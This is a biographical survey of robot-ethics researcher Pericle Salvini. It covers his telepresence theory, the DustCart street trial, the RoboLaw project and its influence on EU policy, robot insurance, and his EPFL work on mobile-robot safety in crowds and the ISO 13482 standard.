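# Pericle Salvini: a career in the ethics, law and safety of robots

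## How did a theatre scholar come to work on robots?

Pericle Salvini is an Italian researcher who works on the ethics, law and safety of robots that move among people. He took a first degree in foreign languages and a master's in theatre studies before moving into engineering with a doctorate in biorobotics. He spent the first part of his research career at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, where he worked on DustBot, a project that tested a rubbish-collecting robot in a small Tuscan town, and managed RoboLaw, a European project on how the law should treat robots. He then joined EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, to study the safety of mobile robots in crowds, and later RoboTIPS, an Oxford project on the investigation of robot accidents. *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper he wrote with eleven others, lists his affiliation as the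 University of Oxford.

### The fields he joined

Biorobotics combines the study of living bodies with the building of machines. *Roboetica e Biorobotica* (2007), a paper from two Sant'Anna laboratories, divides the field into robots that copy something from biology, such as humanoids and animal-like machines, and devices for medicine, from surgical instruments to bionic limbs. Service robots do useful work for people outside industrial production, and the paper dates their first designs to around the 1980s.

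In factories, the safety rule was simple: robots and people did not interact, and the operator was responsible for following the guidelines (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021, *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*). That rule cannot work for a service robot, such as one that cleans a train station, because it shares the floor with passers-by who neither control it nor know how it works.

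Two areas of research developed around this problem, and Salvini has worked in both. The first, human-robot interaction, is the study of how people and robots act towards each other and how engineers should design robots for these interactions. The second is the study of the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises, carried out alongside its engineering. Salvini's earlier papers often call this area "technoethics" or "roboethics".

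### His training

The main source for Salvini's education is a short biography in Robohub's *Ethical, social and legal issues with Pericle Salvini* (2013), a podcast page from his years as a research fellow in Pisa. He studied foreign languages and literatures at Pisa's university, graduating in 2000, and wrote his thesis about theatre and technology. A master's in theatre studies followed in 2005 at Lancaster University in England, where he worked on telepresence art by Eduardo Kac, Roy Ascott and Paul Sermon. He received his doctorate in 2008, jointly from the IMT Institute for Advanced Studies in Lucca and Sant'Anna, with a thesis on robot design and its ethical, legal and social implications. The biography does not name a supervisor or cover the years between 2000 and 2005.

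It also doesn't explain his move from theatre to robotics. The most likely link is his Lancaster dissertation. *Human Presence and Robotic Mediations* (Salvini, 2014), an essay in a philosophy journal, gives the dissertation's full title, which names two more artists, Norman White and Doug Back, and describes telepresence art as "a disorganised space of potential reciprocity". Reciprocity was the idea he carried into robotics.

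### Telepresence, and two beds in Finland

Telepresence means being or feeling present, through technology, in a place where one's body is not. Most researchers treat it as the user's feeling of "being there".

Sermon's *Telematic Dreaming*, first shown in Kajaani, Finland, in 1992, is a good example of what the artists were trying to do. A video link connects two double beds set some distance apart. Sermon lies on a blue bed under a camera, and a chroma-key mixer removes the blue from the picture (Ars Electronica, *Telematic Dreaming*, 2007). A projector above the second bed, in a darkened room, casts his live image on to the sheets, where a visitor can lie down next to it. A second camera films the visitor beside the image and sends the picture to monitors near Sermon, so he can see what the visitor is doing and respond.

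Participants could not feel each other, but according to Archive of Digital Art's *Telematic Dreaming*, the projection was so suggestive that touching the image became an intimate act. The work affected the artist too. In *Telematic Vision*, Sermon (1994) called it "psychologically alarming" to have his own body appear live on a bed 500 miles away. Leonardo's *Telematic Dreaming by Paul Sermon* describes the piece as a live theatrical event with the visitors as key performers, which may help explain why a student of theatre would choose it.

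In Salvini's reading, Ascott, Sermon and Kac wanted to recreate at a distance a relation in which each side can act on the other and get a response, rather than to immerse anyone. In *Telematic Dreaming*, both people can see and be seen. For Salvini, what matters is that each can respond to the other. Someone watching a recording of the same bed might have just as strong a feeling of "being there", but the figure on the sheets could not move over to make room.

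### The 2006 paper: steering with the head

The robotics counterpart to the two beds is teleoperation, in which a person drives a distant machine. Salvini lists four components: the human operator, the interface at the near end, a communication link, and the robot at the far end with its motors and sensors. Such systems inspect nuclear plants, explore the sea floor and assist in surgery.

Salvini published *From Robotic Tele-Operation to Tele-Presence* in 2006, two years before his doctorate. His co-authors were Cecilia Laschi and Paolo Dario, according to the publication list in Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *SALVINI, Pericle*. The three distinguish telepresence from teleoperation by requiring that the mediation disappear and that the operator become integrated, in mind and body, with what they call the "robotic alias".

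A joystick hinders both, because the driver must first turn the thought "left" into a movement of the hand. Salvini, Laschi and Dario looked to neuroscience for a more natural way to steer. When people walk along a curve, they turn their heads toward the inside of it about 200 milliseconds before they change direction. The researchers' experiments confirmed that people driving a robot do the same. They suggested that an interface could use the head movement to detect where the driver means to steer. This would give the robot the information early without giving the driver anything extra to think about.

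At the end of the paper, the authors argue that technological mediation also has psychological and social effects, and that moral disengagement and abstraction may themselves cause a loss of presence. This is an unusual argument for a paper about steering, and it seems to reflect the Lancaster dissertation.

An engineer could accept the experiment and still doubt the proposal. Drivers may turn their heads before they steer, but they also turn them toward a noise or an open door, and a controller would have to tell these movements apart. The demand that mediation disappear may also be hard to meet in practice. Telepresence specialists at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, pursue much the same ideal, which they call transparency and which is achieved when the user cannot tell remote presence from local presence. But they put stability first. Delays and lost data can destabilise the loop of forces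 between operator and robot, and keeping it stable often reduces transparency. If so, mediation is a matter of degree, and a definition that requires it to vanish is more useful as a target than for classifying real machines.

### Presence as reciprocity

Salvini developed the theoretical half of this work alone. In August 2006 he had a paper, "Presence: A network of reciprocal relations", at a workshop in Cleveland. ISPR's *PRESENCE 2006* (2006) lists it among studies of video games, virtual reality and telemedicine. The 2014 essay gives the full argument, starting with Roger Copeland's 1990 writing on stage presence. Copeland tied presence to how a theatre's architecture and technology promote or inhibit a sense of reciprocity between actors and spectators. This makes presence a property of the relation between them rather than a gift that some actors have.

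Salvini extends this idea from the theatre to life in general. When we touch something, we feel it press back, and when we look at other people, they can see us. He defines presence as this two-way relation, either between people or between a person and their surroundings. It has a moral side, because people whose actions can get a response have to take that response into account. He uses "responsibility" literally, to mean the possibility of responding.

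Salvini argues that technology both extends some power of the body and detaches the body from whatever it acts on, which he calls the "double logic of mediation". A camera and screen bring a distant event close while shielding the viewer from it. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, lets the wearer lift a heavy load without feeling its weight. A worker who handles hazardous material through a robot avoids the radiation. Salvini argues that these benefits come from making a two-way relation one-way, and that doing so can cause harm elsewhere. Following the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, he holds that power belongs to the side that can act without the other being able to respond, and weapons are his clearest example.

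The essay includes a counterexample from engineering. Researchers were then building hand prostheses that restore amputees' sense of touch through the nerves, so design can put back the lost direction. Salvini accepts this and attributes the present lack of full feedback to technical limits. But he expects designers to go further once those limits fall. A hand that can transmit heat and pain can also be designed to leave them out, and he wonders whether the law will have to specify which thresholds, biological or artificial, a prosthesis should use. This is probably the most practical passage in his writing on presence, because it turns a philosophical worry into a design decision.

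### The 2012 paper: a test for social robots

Two years before that essay, in *Presence, reciprocity and robotic mediations*, Salvini (2012) had tried to use the theory to separate acceptable technologies from unacceptable ones. He argues that a medium that inhibits presence "deserves ethical evaluation", because it prevents mutual exchange and so creates a form of power. He applies this to autonomous social robots, which are designed to operate among people and interact with them without a human at the controls.

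Salvini treats autonomous social robots as a special case because they replace human presence with a simulation, whereas a teleoperated robot has a person controlling it, however far away. This raises questions about what happens to legal, moral and social responsibility, and how the simulation affects the people who deal with it. He puts the point more starkly in a note to the 2014 essay, where he calls the autonomous robot the utmost kind of human enhancement, since it detaches a human being completely from presence in the world.

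The obvious objection is that the test is too broad. In 2006 Salvini and his co-authors wrote as though technological mediation could disappear, but by 2014 he was writing that it "always disrupts presence". Even a telephone call disrupts it, because the speakers can't see or touch each other. If a telephone call needs ethical evaluation, so does nearly everything engineers have built, and the theory gives no way to tell which cases are worse.

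Salvini could reply that he asks for an evaluation, not a ban. A design team could also make some use of his questions about which channels a machine cuts and whether the person at the far end can respond. These questions make a decent checklist, but they seem to fall some way short of the line between acceptable and unacceptable that the paper set out to draw.

### The 2014 chapter: simulacra

A simulacrum is an imitation that takes the place of the real thing. Salvini's 2014 book chapter, *Of Robots and Simulacra*, keeps the framework of the 2012 paper but puts more weight on the people who encounter the imitation. He writes that the physical and psychological effects of simulated human presence are still unknown, especially for children, elderly people and disabled people, and he wants researchers to study them carefully.

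He expected readers to take him for a technophobe or a Luddite, but says he is the opposite. He thinks that human beings are technical by nature, but that scientific interest and economics also push technology toward choices that do not always serve the survival of the species. He believes roboethics should identify dangers and benefits and find ways to steer development.

An engineer could agree that the effects are unknown but conclude instead that they call for trials, and a trial needs a comparison. A robot companion might replace a daughter's visits, or it might be given to someone whom nobody visits. The worry about replacing human presence is much weaker in the second case, and the chapter's framework, which is built for the first, has less to offer there.

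It is also hard to say where simulation begins. In his slides *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Robotics*, Salvini (2022) pointed out that even Baxter, an industrial robot designed to work alongside people, has a humanoid face. A designer might answer that a face can be a safety feature, for instance if the eyes glance toward where the arm is about to move. The theory of presence alone cannot settle whether such a face deceives anyone, so experiments are needed.

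### Back to the theatre

Salvini kept working in theatre. During the pandemic, when he was managing director of GREAT Robotics, he and the actor Dario Focardi devised *Cosa può un robot* ("What can a robot do"), a remote project for primary schools in Cascina, near Pisa. In an interview with IIT OpenTalk, *From Theatre, to theatre in schools* (2021), Focardi said the children rewrote Little Red Riding Hood with him and learned the basics of coding with Salvini. Then, from their classrooms, they drove what was effectively a telepresence robot, a small machine with a camera on its head, through a maze that the theatre's craftsmen had built, from Red Riding Hood's home to her grandmother's house.

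Focardi had also acted opposite EGO, a robot that another actor controlled. One of the difficulties he mentioned to IIT OpenTalk was that the robot gave him no physical reaction.

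## What did Salvini do at Sant'Anna with Paolo Dario and Cecilia Laschi?

At Sant'Anna, Salvini's interest in robots among people led him to work with robots on real streets. After his doctorate he was a research fellow at the school's BioRobotics Institute, directed by Paolo Dario, a professor of biomedical robotics. According to the World Economic Forum's *Paolo Dario*, Dario was president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, in 2002 and 2003. Cecilia Laschi, a roboticist, co-wrote every paper dated 2006 to 2011 in Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's list of Salvini's publications, and none after that. Dario's name appears in the list until 2018.

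From 2011 to 2014 Salvini co-chaired the same IEEE society's technical committee on human-robot interaction and communication, according to his biography in *On Robots and Insurance* (2016), an article he wrote with the lawyer Andrea Bertolini and seven others. The biography lists him at the BioRobotics Institute, but the school's publication database lists him under its institute of law, politics and development. The most likely reason is his work on RoboLaw.

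### DustCart in Peccioli

DustBot was an EU-funded project to develop robots for keeping towns clean. Sant'Anna coordinated the project, which ran from December 2006 to November 2009, and Salvini was on the team. The engineers built two kinds of robot, DustClean for cleaning streets and DustCart for collecting household rubbish. DustCart was about the size of a person and could get through narrow alleys, according to Vision Systems Design's *Europe shows its first mobile robotic bin-on-call* (2010).

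DustCart's longest test came after the project had ended. From 15 June to 7 August 2010, the robot ran a rubbish service in Peccioli, a medieval hill town of about 5,000 people in Tuscany. Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011) stress that residents used the robot rather than watching a demonstration. They knew of no earlier case of a service robot working in an urban environment for so long.

A resident called a toll-free number to have a bag of rubbish collected. A computer system took the call, assigned a robot and sent a text message with the arrival time. The robot, built on a Segway base, drove to the door, steering around obstacles. Spoken messages guided the resident, who used the robot's touch screen to open the bin and select paper, plastic or unsorted waste. DustCart then took the bag to a discharge site.

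The route was only about 300 metres long, but the organisers chose the busiest part of town so that people would notice the robot. Shops, bars and restaurants lined both sides, and cars could still use the road. The town set aside a lane for DustCart and put up warning signs. The authors describe the robot as working "in complete autonomy". It did drive itself, but with help from beacons, cameras and two operators in a control station. The authors acknowledge that conditions were partly controlled.

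The robot operated on 47 days, for 454 hours in all. It made 382 collections, travelled 114.6 kilometres and carried away 560.3 kilograms of rubbish. It provided a working but lightly used service, averaging about eight collections a day of about a kilogram and a half each.

The sources give different numbers of participants. Salvini and colleagues report 35 users at the start of their article, but later write that the organisers accepted the first 24 applicants from the 110 families and businesses in the test area. The insurance article gives 24 families and 10 businesses, a total of 34, which nearly reconciles the two figures. One press account from the time gave around 100 households, probably because it counted everyone in the area.

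No accidents occurred. The main difficulty was traffic, because even with a separate lane the streets were too narrow for both robots and cars. The trial was also too short to find out how the town's dustmen and other road users would feel about a permanent robot.

Salvini and his co-authors concluded that the inhabitants accepted DustCart. They attributed this to the convenience of a service that came to the door when called, especially for elderly people and shop workers, and to the residents' trust in their local government. The municipality had held two public meetings, one of which included training. Some doubters changed their minds when someone reminded them of Oscar, a dustman who used to drive his truck over when people called him.

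This is weaker evidence of acceptance than it sounds, because the users had volunteered and their town had been working with Sant'Anna on research projects since 1995. The houses also had no normal waste collection during the trial, so using the robot did not show that people preferred it. The trial is better evidence that a robot can provide such a service than that an ordinary town would choose one.

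### Bullying a robot

In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) observed how people behaved around robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people in particular were extremely curious about the robots and quite often treated them aggressively.

The researchers called this "bullying", meaning any improper and violent behaviour intended to damage a robot or impede its operation. They concluded that it could become a serious obstacle to the use and safety of robots unless designers dealt with it from early in a project.

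The results were preliminary, and the definition is hard to apply by watching people, because it depends on intention. A teenager who steps in front of a robot may want to stop it working or just to see whether it brakes. Curiosity should fade as people get used to the robot, while hostility might not. Designers can't learn which to expect from a demonstration, because the robots are new to most of the crowd.

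The Peccioli trial did not show whether people would abuse the robot either. The team wrote that it had offered neither the time nor the conditions to find out. As an example of what could happen, they described a group surrounding the robot and blocking its way. A robot that avoids people for safety is easy to trap like this without anyone touching it. Salvini returned to this point at EPFL, in his work on safety standards.

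### A vehicle without a driver

Before DustCart could use the streets, its makers had to work out its legal status. The Italian highway code defines a vehicle as a machine that travels on the road, driven by a human. DustCart had no driver, so the code did not clearly cover it, and the compulsory insurance for road vehicles did not apply to it.

The team worked around this for the trial. The robot had its own lane and signs. Its makers paid an extra insurance premium of about €800, but this did not cover damage to the robot itself, which their broker thought especially hard to insure. Signs also told passers-by about the cameras, as Italian data protection law required. The authors said that these solutions were suitable only for a temporary test and that the classification problem remained.

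Salvini worked on the problem in two other publications. In 2010, he and eleven co-authors published a study in *Advanced Robotics* of Italian law and the use of robots in urban areas. In 2011, he wrote "Do service robots need a driving licence?" with Laschi and Dario.

A driving licence shows that someone has passed a test of competence and identifies who is responsible for their driving. Engineers could devise a test for a robot's hardware and software, but a robot cannot pay a fine or compensate an injured cyclist, so the law would still have to establish whether its maker, owner or operator is responsible. In Peccioli, the organisers relied on an insurance policy and close supervision instead, which would be expensive to repeat in every town.

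"Design for Acceptability" (2010), also written with Laschi and Dario, reflects the same concern with life outside the laboratory. It mainly argues that designers should aim for robots to coexist with human society, a broader goal than making a product that its users like. As the Peccioli article explains, a person can decide not to buy a vacuum cleaner, but people who never asked for DustCart still had to share the road with it. Its acceptability therefore depended on them too, and on legal and ethical questions that a survey of users would miss.

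### RoboLaw

RoboLaw took such questions to the European level. It ran from 2012 to 2014 and cost €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to Robohub (2014). According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, researchers and manufacturers had complained that they could not properly judge their risks and duties without a clear analysis of how the law applied to robots.

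Salvini was the project manager. The coordinator was Erica Palmerini, who won a World Technology Award for law in 2013. Sant'Anna's partners included the law and technology institute at Tilburg in the Netherlands (TILT), LMU Munich and Humboldt University in Berlin.

The researchers first surveyed existing law on health and safety, liability, intellectual property, data protection, and whether a machine can enter into a contract. They compared several countries, including Italy, Germany, the United States, Japan and China. They also met insurers, carmakers, trade unions and surgeons who operate with robots, among others.

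They decided that robotics was too varied for a single answer. Some machines might need new rules, while existing law could cover others with some adaptation. So they studied four applications separately (automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots). For each one, they examined the ethical issues first. Robohub explains that they then analysed which legal rules applied and whether those rules gave people desirable incentives, and offered alternatives where they did not.

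The recommendations were correspondingly specific:

- **Automated cars:** The Tilburg group thought that product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, might discourage them from selling automated cars. They suggested that insurance could reduce this effect, and that Europe should seriously consider Sweden's first-party system, in which injured people claim from the insurance on their own vehicle.
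- **Surgical robots:** European rules controlled the safety of the device but ignored whether the surgeon could use it. The researchers proposed special training, a final exam and a European certificate.
- **Prostheses:** The researchers doubted that ordinary product liability gave makers and users the best incentives, and argued for alternative rules on safety and compensation.
- **Care robots:** They weighed the help a robot could give elderly and disabled people against the danger of isolation and loss of dignity, and made policy recommendations on acceptance, safety and liability.

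The proposal for surgeons is the most concrete of these and the easiest to turn into law. The liability proposals involve a harder trade-off. The researchers recognised that heavy liability can make robots safer and help the public accept them, but can also slow their development.

How much of this was Salvini's own work is hard to establish. The insurance article cites RoboLaw's main product, the *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, as the work of "Palmerini et al.", but his biography in the same article calls him "co-author and project manager" of RoboLaw. He is fifth of six authors on the journal article that drew general lessons from the project. Care robots were the subject of one of the two case studies that Sant'Anna handled alone, and in 2015 he published a paper of his own on their ethical, legal and social issues, so he may have contributed most to the content there. The legal arguments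 about liability are mainly the lawyers' work.

### The European Parliament's resolution

The consortium released its guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the European Parliament two days later. Bertolini and Palmerini also wrote a paper for the Parliament, *Regulating Robotics* (2014). On 16 February 2017 the Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

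Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the member who drafted the Parliament's report, gave the best evidence of a connection. She told Weng (2016) in an interview, *A European perspective on robot law*, that RoboLaw's outcome "laid the cornerstone of our work in the European Parliament". She had learned of the project at a workshop in autumn 2014.

The wording also suggests a link. RoboLaw's final summary states that under existing law robots "cannot be held liable themselves for acts or omissions" that harm others, but that people may be liable if the cause can be traced to them and they could have foreseen and avoided the robot's behaviour. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the text that went to the vote, makes the same points in the same order and in nearly the same words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

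National Law Review went further and described the whole resolution as based on RoboLaw's reports. That is probably too strong, since the opening citations of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) name a study for the Parliament's own technology panel and do not mention RoboLaw. The resolution also takes a bolder line, stating that traditional rules will not suffice when a robot can make autonomous decisions. Delvaux-Stehres was willing to consider legal personality for robots as a later step, while RoboLaw had discussed this as a theoretical possibility and listed the difficulties.

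Such a resolution is a request to the Commission and does not itself change the law. The legal study *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* treats the EU's new Machinery Regulation as part of the response, but calls it a "limited and conservative fulfilment" of the Parliament's vision. The regulation does not fully apply until 2027.

On the RoboTIPS team page, Salvini has since described RoboLaw as "a milestone in raising awareness" of the implications of robotics. The description is his own, but it seems fair given the interview and the shared wording.

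### Why robots are hard to insure

The 2016 insurance article by Bertolini and colleagues returns to the problem that the €800 premium had hidden. Insurers base a premium on how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, but for a new type of robot nobody has the data to estimate either. Insurers may then refuse cover, offer an existing contract that doesn't fit, or charge more to be safe. Each of these can keep a useful robot off the market.

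Insurers need accident records, which come from robots in use, but putting a robot into use may require insurance. To break this circle, Salvini and his co-authors propose extensive testing in realistic settings, including special zones with relaxed rules. They use Peccioli as an example of how far the current approach falls short. The extra premium there was not based on an exact calculation of DustCart's risks, so the contract was potentially hazardous for both sides. They consider this arrangement tolerable for an exceptional test but "absolutely inadequate" for selling the robot to the public.

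They think compulsory insurance would not solve this and could make it worse, because people would have to buy a policy that companies don't know how to price. They also object to making the owner of a fully autonomous car pay for insurance when no human can intervene in its driving. This objection fits poorly with RoboLaw's interest in the Swedish system, where the owner still buys the policy.

On liability, they argue that there is no legal gap because existing law already covers every robot, though whether it does so in the best way is still open. They treat robots as products, and think that only a machine able to freely determine its own will and desires would justify a different approach. Their position is more cautious than the one the Parliament took a year later.

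The article also distinguishes "hard" damage, to the body, from "soft" damage, to a person's mental, social or emotional life. A robot that makes its user feel compelled to look after it does soft damage. This is close to Salvini's worry about simulated human presence, and the article cites "Design for Acceptability" when it calls for methods that assess both kinds of risk. But soft damage makes the shortage of data much worse, because an insurer can find the date and cost of a broken wrist but would struggle to say when someone's attachment to a robot became a loss, or how much it cost.

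### Educational robotics

By 2016 Salvini was also working on educational robotics (the use of robots in teaching) and had founded GREAT Robotics, a spin-off company for education, entertainment and art. Two papers followed in 2018, both with E. Castro as first author and Dario as a co-author. One is about whether educational robotics can introduce young children to robotics, and how to measure the result. The other is about the design of a training course for teachers and how their attitudes to educational robotics changed.

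## What did he work on at EPFL with Aude Billard's group?

At EPFL, Salvini returned to the problem of how a robot can move safely through a crowd that has not made room for it. DustCart had mostly avoided this problem in Peccioli by using a reserved lane. Salvini worked in the Learning Algorithms and Systems Laboratory (LASA), headed by the roboticist Aude Billard, and wrote three papers there with her and Diego Paez-Granados, a postdoctoral researcher.

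### CrowdBot

The papers came out of CrowdBot, an EU project (grant 779942) on whether robots can navigate dense crowds. Inria, a French research institute, led the seven partners, and the budget was €4 million, according to GDI Hub's *CROWDBOT*. As Inria's *CrowdBot* explains, engineers program today's robots to stop when they get too close to a person. This keeps the robots out of busy places, and the project started from that limit.

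The partners chose three test cases: a semi-autonomous wheelchair, the humanoid robot Pepper, and cuyBot, a robot under development that people in a tight crowd would touch and push. They also set up an Ethical and Safety Advisory Board to write guidelines, according to CORDIS.

The partners did not want to limit the project to small, soft, slow robots, which would be fairly safe. They wrote on CORDIS that any robot, "big and small, heavy and light", must be able to keep pace with the crowd around it. This made the question of injury hard to avoid.

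Salvini's dates at EPFL are unpublished, so they can only be estimated from his publications. CORDIS's *Safe Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* lists a 2018 conference item from the project, "From freezing to jostling robots", which he wrote with Julien Pettré and three others, so he had probably joined the project by then. A workshop paper followed in 2020 and two journal articles in 2021, the year he moved to Oxford.

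### Why the existing injury data do not fit

In *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, Salvini and colleagues looked for data on how badly a mobile robot could hurt a pedestrian. Most robot collision data came from tests on industrial arms. The tests mostly used masses of up to 24 kilograms, with some at 67, and speeds of 2 to 18 metres per second. Mobile robots weigh between 20 and 250 kilograms, are expected to travel at up to 2 metres per second, and mainly hit the legs. At the same speed, the heaviest of them has about ten times the kinetic energy of a 24-kilogram arm.

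Car crash data don't apply well to robots either. Cars travel roughly ten times as fast, and metal doesn't strike their occupants' skin directly. The usual measures of injury can also give conflicting results. A collision with a robot arm may count as minor on the head injury criterion, which is based on acceleration, but as serious when judged by chest compression.

Existing results for heavier machines were mixed. Two studies with dummies of children aged six and ten used masses of 80 to 200 kilograms, at 0.55 and 1.66 metres per second, and found a low probability of minor or moderate injury. Research on robot arms, however, suggested that injuries were unavoidable above 16 kilograms and that such robots should almost stop near people. If that applied to mobile robots, every machine in the weight range under study would have to move very slowly near people.

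Paez-Granados, Salvini, Billard and their colleague David Gonon proposed a way to fill this gap in their 2020 workshop paper, *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians*. An assessor would identify the points where robot and pedestrian could touch, estimate the injuries, and recommend changes to the robot's design and control. Using body models of a man and a child, the four tried the method in simulation on Qolo, a robotic wheelchair that lets its user stand.

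LASA later ran physical crash tests in Bern with Qolo and two kinds of dummies. Collisions at under 6 kilometres per hour could cause serious injuries, according to EPFL's *Control for wheelchair robots to mitigate risk of collision in crowds*. That is almost exactly the higher speed used in the child-dummy studies, which had reassuring results. The results may differ because the robots had different shapes or struck different parts of the body. A single safe speed for all mobile robots looks unlikely. Paez-Granados and Billard published the crash-test paper in 2022, and Salvini is not an author.

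### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Most navigation software tries to avoid all contact. In a packed corridor there may be no contact-free path, so the robot stands still, which roboticists call the "freezing robot problem". It then fails to do its job and becomes an obstacle. If it stops suddenly, the people behind may walk into it.

Salvini and his co-authors point out that people in crowds brush against each other all the time. Robots could do the same if engineers kept the forces low, covered the machine in soft material, and removed hooks and sharp edges. They argue that in some crowds, gently pushing one person forward would do less harm than stopping and causing a pile-up. LASA built a version of this into Qolo, whose front bumpers measure contact force so that the robot can limit it while continuing to move around the obstacle.

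Some evidence suggests that people would tolerate this. The article reviews experiments by Shrestha and colleagues in which people who were standing still moved fairly consistently in the direction a robot arm pushed them. They reacted much more favourably when the robot gave a spoken warning first. But other studies it reviews found that a robot passing close by raised people's anxiety whatever its speed, and that pedestrians' fear of a personal mobility vehicle grew as the crowd got denser. This complicates the proposal, because a robot would most need to make contact in dense crowds.

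### A wheelchair, a humanoid and a closing gate

The authors think hazards depend so much on the place, the crowd and the robot that general statements are of little use, so they work through five scenarios. Most take place in an airport. A traveller with reduced mobility drives a semi-autonomous wheelchair, which combines the driver's commands with data from its sensors. Pepper follows with the luggage and must stay within two metres to keep its wireless link to the wheelchair.

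In the mildest version, the gate is closing when a group of teenagers comes the other way. Some find Pepper cute and step up to touch it. The robot stops to avoid hurting them and loses the wheelchair, and the traveller misses the plane.

Another version ends in an injury. Bystanders block Pepper's way, so it touches a woman on the shoulder and asks to pass. Startled, she turns and knocks it off balance. Pepper throws its arms forward to steady itself and hits a passer-by. Its arm is built to yield, so it bounces off without hurting the person, but the recoil spins Pepper towards the wheelchair. The wheelchair detects this and jerks forward to protect its user. It rolls over a frail elderly person's foot and catches someone else's coat, while Pepper crashes to the floor.

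This scenario is useful because nearly every step is a safety or courtesy function working as designed. An engineer who tested the yielding arm and the wheelchair's evasive move separately would probably pass both. The outcome also depends on who is standing nearby. According to the paper, a pedestrian in ski boots might have suffered a minor injury.

These are constructed cases, though, not measured accidents. The chain needs half a dozen events to happen in sequence, and nobody knows how often that would occur. The most striking real collision the authors cite is the first pedestrian death associated with self-driving technology, which involved a car. The scenarios are good for finding hazards to test for, but a regulator or an insurer can't use them to work out how large the risk is.

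The remaining cases are more ordinary. In one, a passer-by with heavy bags crosses safely in front of several Pepper robots because an interface shows that they have detected her, how long they will wait and where they will go next. In another, a robot that leads its user on outdoor runs breaks the strap of a pedestrian's handbag. The pedestrian asks the runner to pay, and the runner turns to the manufacturer, which replies that the user manual explained how to slow the robot down. The authors do not settle who should pay, a question close to Salvini's earlier work on liability.

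### Contact, intended and unintended, and fear

The article sorts physical hazards by whether anyone intended the contact. Unintended contact includes being hit, crushed, pushed or dragged. Contact that traps someone is worse than a blow they can pull back from. An airport operator has less control over this than a factory manager, who knows the layout and the workers. Sensors are part of the problem because a common arrangement, with a laser scanner on top and proximity sensors near the floor, leaves large blind areas around a wheelchair. The article recommends several depth cameras instead.

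Either the robot or the person may make contact on purpose. A robot may touch someone's back to ask them to move, or brush past them because that is the safest option. A person may tap a guide robot on the shoulder to slow it down, hug it, or shove it over. The control software has to distinguish a tap from a crash almost at once and without false alarms, which the article describes as one of the hardest technical problems in this area. People also need to know which parts of the robot respond to touch, but passers-by have had no instructions.

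A robot can pose psychological hazards without touching anyone. People may feel watched by its cameras, find its movements eerie, be unable to tell what it is about to do, or become attached to it. These entries in the hazard table restate Salvini's earlier worry about simulated human presence in a form that a designer can at least act on.

A British standard, BS 8611:2016, calls such effects "ethical harms". The three authors prefer "psychological hazards", because they regard safety as one value among several, and ethics as the art of choosing well when values conflict. The change makes sense, but their definition doesn't fit all their examples. They define these hazards as a "(serious) deterioration of people's mental health", yet their table includes a robot whose voice is too metallic. They acknowledge that methods for measuring severity are still needed. Without them, a designer has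 no good way to rank an annoying voice against a child's dependence on a machine.

### Traffic rules for robots

At the end of the article, the authors call for rules on what mobile robots may do in public areas and how fast they may go, compulsory user training where necessary, and informing the public about the dangers. They also ask whether towns should divide pavements like swimming pools, with a fast lane open to robots and a slow one for elderly people and families, and whether there should be speed limits and fines. They suggest that if robots become too numerous, a robotic wheelchair might take priority over a delivery robot, because a person's freedom to move matters more than a faster delivery.

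The argument for priority is the more convincing part. Lanes need space, which Peccioli's streets lacked. A wheelchair driver can be trained, but the strangers in the departure hall can't, so safety would still depend mostly on design and speed. Billard later made similar suggestions to EPFL, including a speed limit for assistive robots and restrictions on delivery robots in crowded areas.

### What EN ISO 13482:2014 leaves out

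Manufacturers usually rely on a technical standard to show that a robot is safe. For robots that work close to people, the main one was EN ISO 13482:2014, which the International Organization for Standardization published as *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. It excludes toys, flying and water-borne robots, industrial, medical and military machines, and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour. The requirements range from batteries and sharp edges to stability, stopping and navigation errors. Its drafters acknowledged that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions.

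Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that this standard cannot guarantee people's safety in public. It lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and it implicitly treats homes and offices as if they presented the same hazards as a street or station. They identify three features of public spaces that it misses:

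- **Crowds:** a robot may have no free path, and stopping may cause an accident.
- **Social norms and personal distance:** pedestrians keep to one side, give way and leave space around strangers, and a robot that does none of this can alarm them.
- **Misbehaviour:** people may block, push or vandalise a robot, as Salvini had seen in his earlier study of robot bullying.

They propose either adding these to EN ISO 13482 or writing a new standard for public spaces.

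There is still a case for specific requirements for public spaces, although a manufacturer could point out that the standard already requires a risk assessment and extends to conditions "which can reasonably be foreseen", such as encounters with a crowd in a railway station or a bored teenager. Without specific requirements, each company decides for itself what counts as safe in a crowd, and there is no common test to pass.

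### The revision

Work on a new edition began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The article appeared that year, but the foreword to the 2024 draft does not mention it. The final draft was submitted for formal approval on 24 July 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics*. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as awaiting approval, so it had not yet replaced the 2014 edition.

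The draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), applies to service robots in general, including professional ones, and has new clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. It comes closest to the EPFL work on contact, with separate sections for collisions and for physical contact during interaction. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits, so the definition gives no say to a pedestrian who doesn't want to be nudged.

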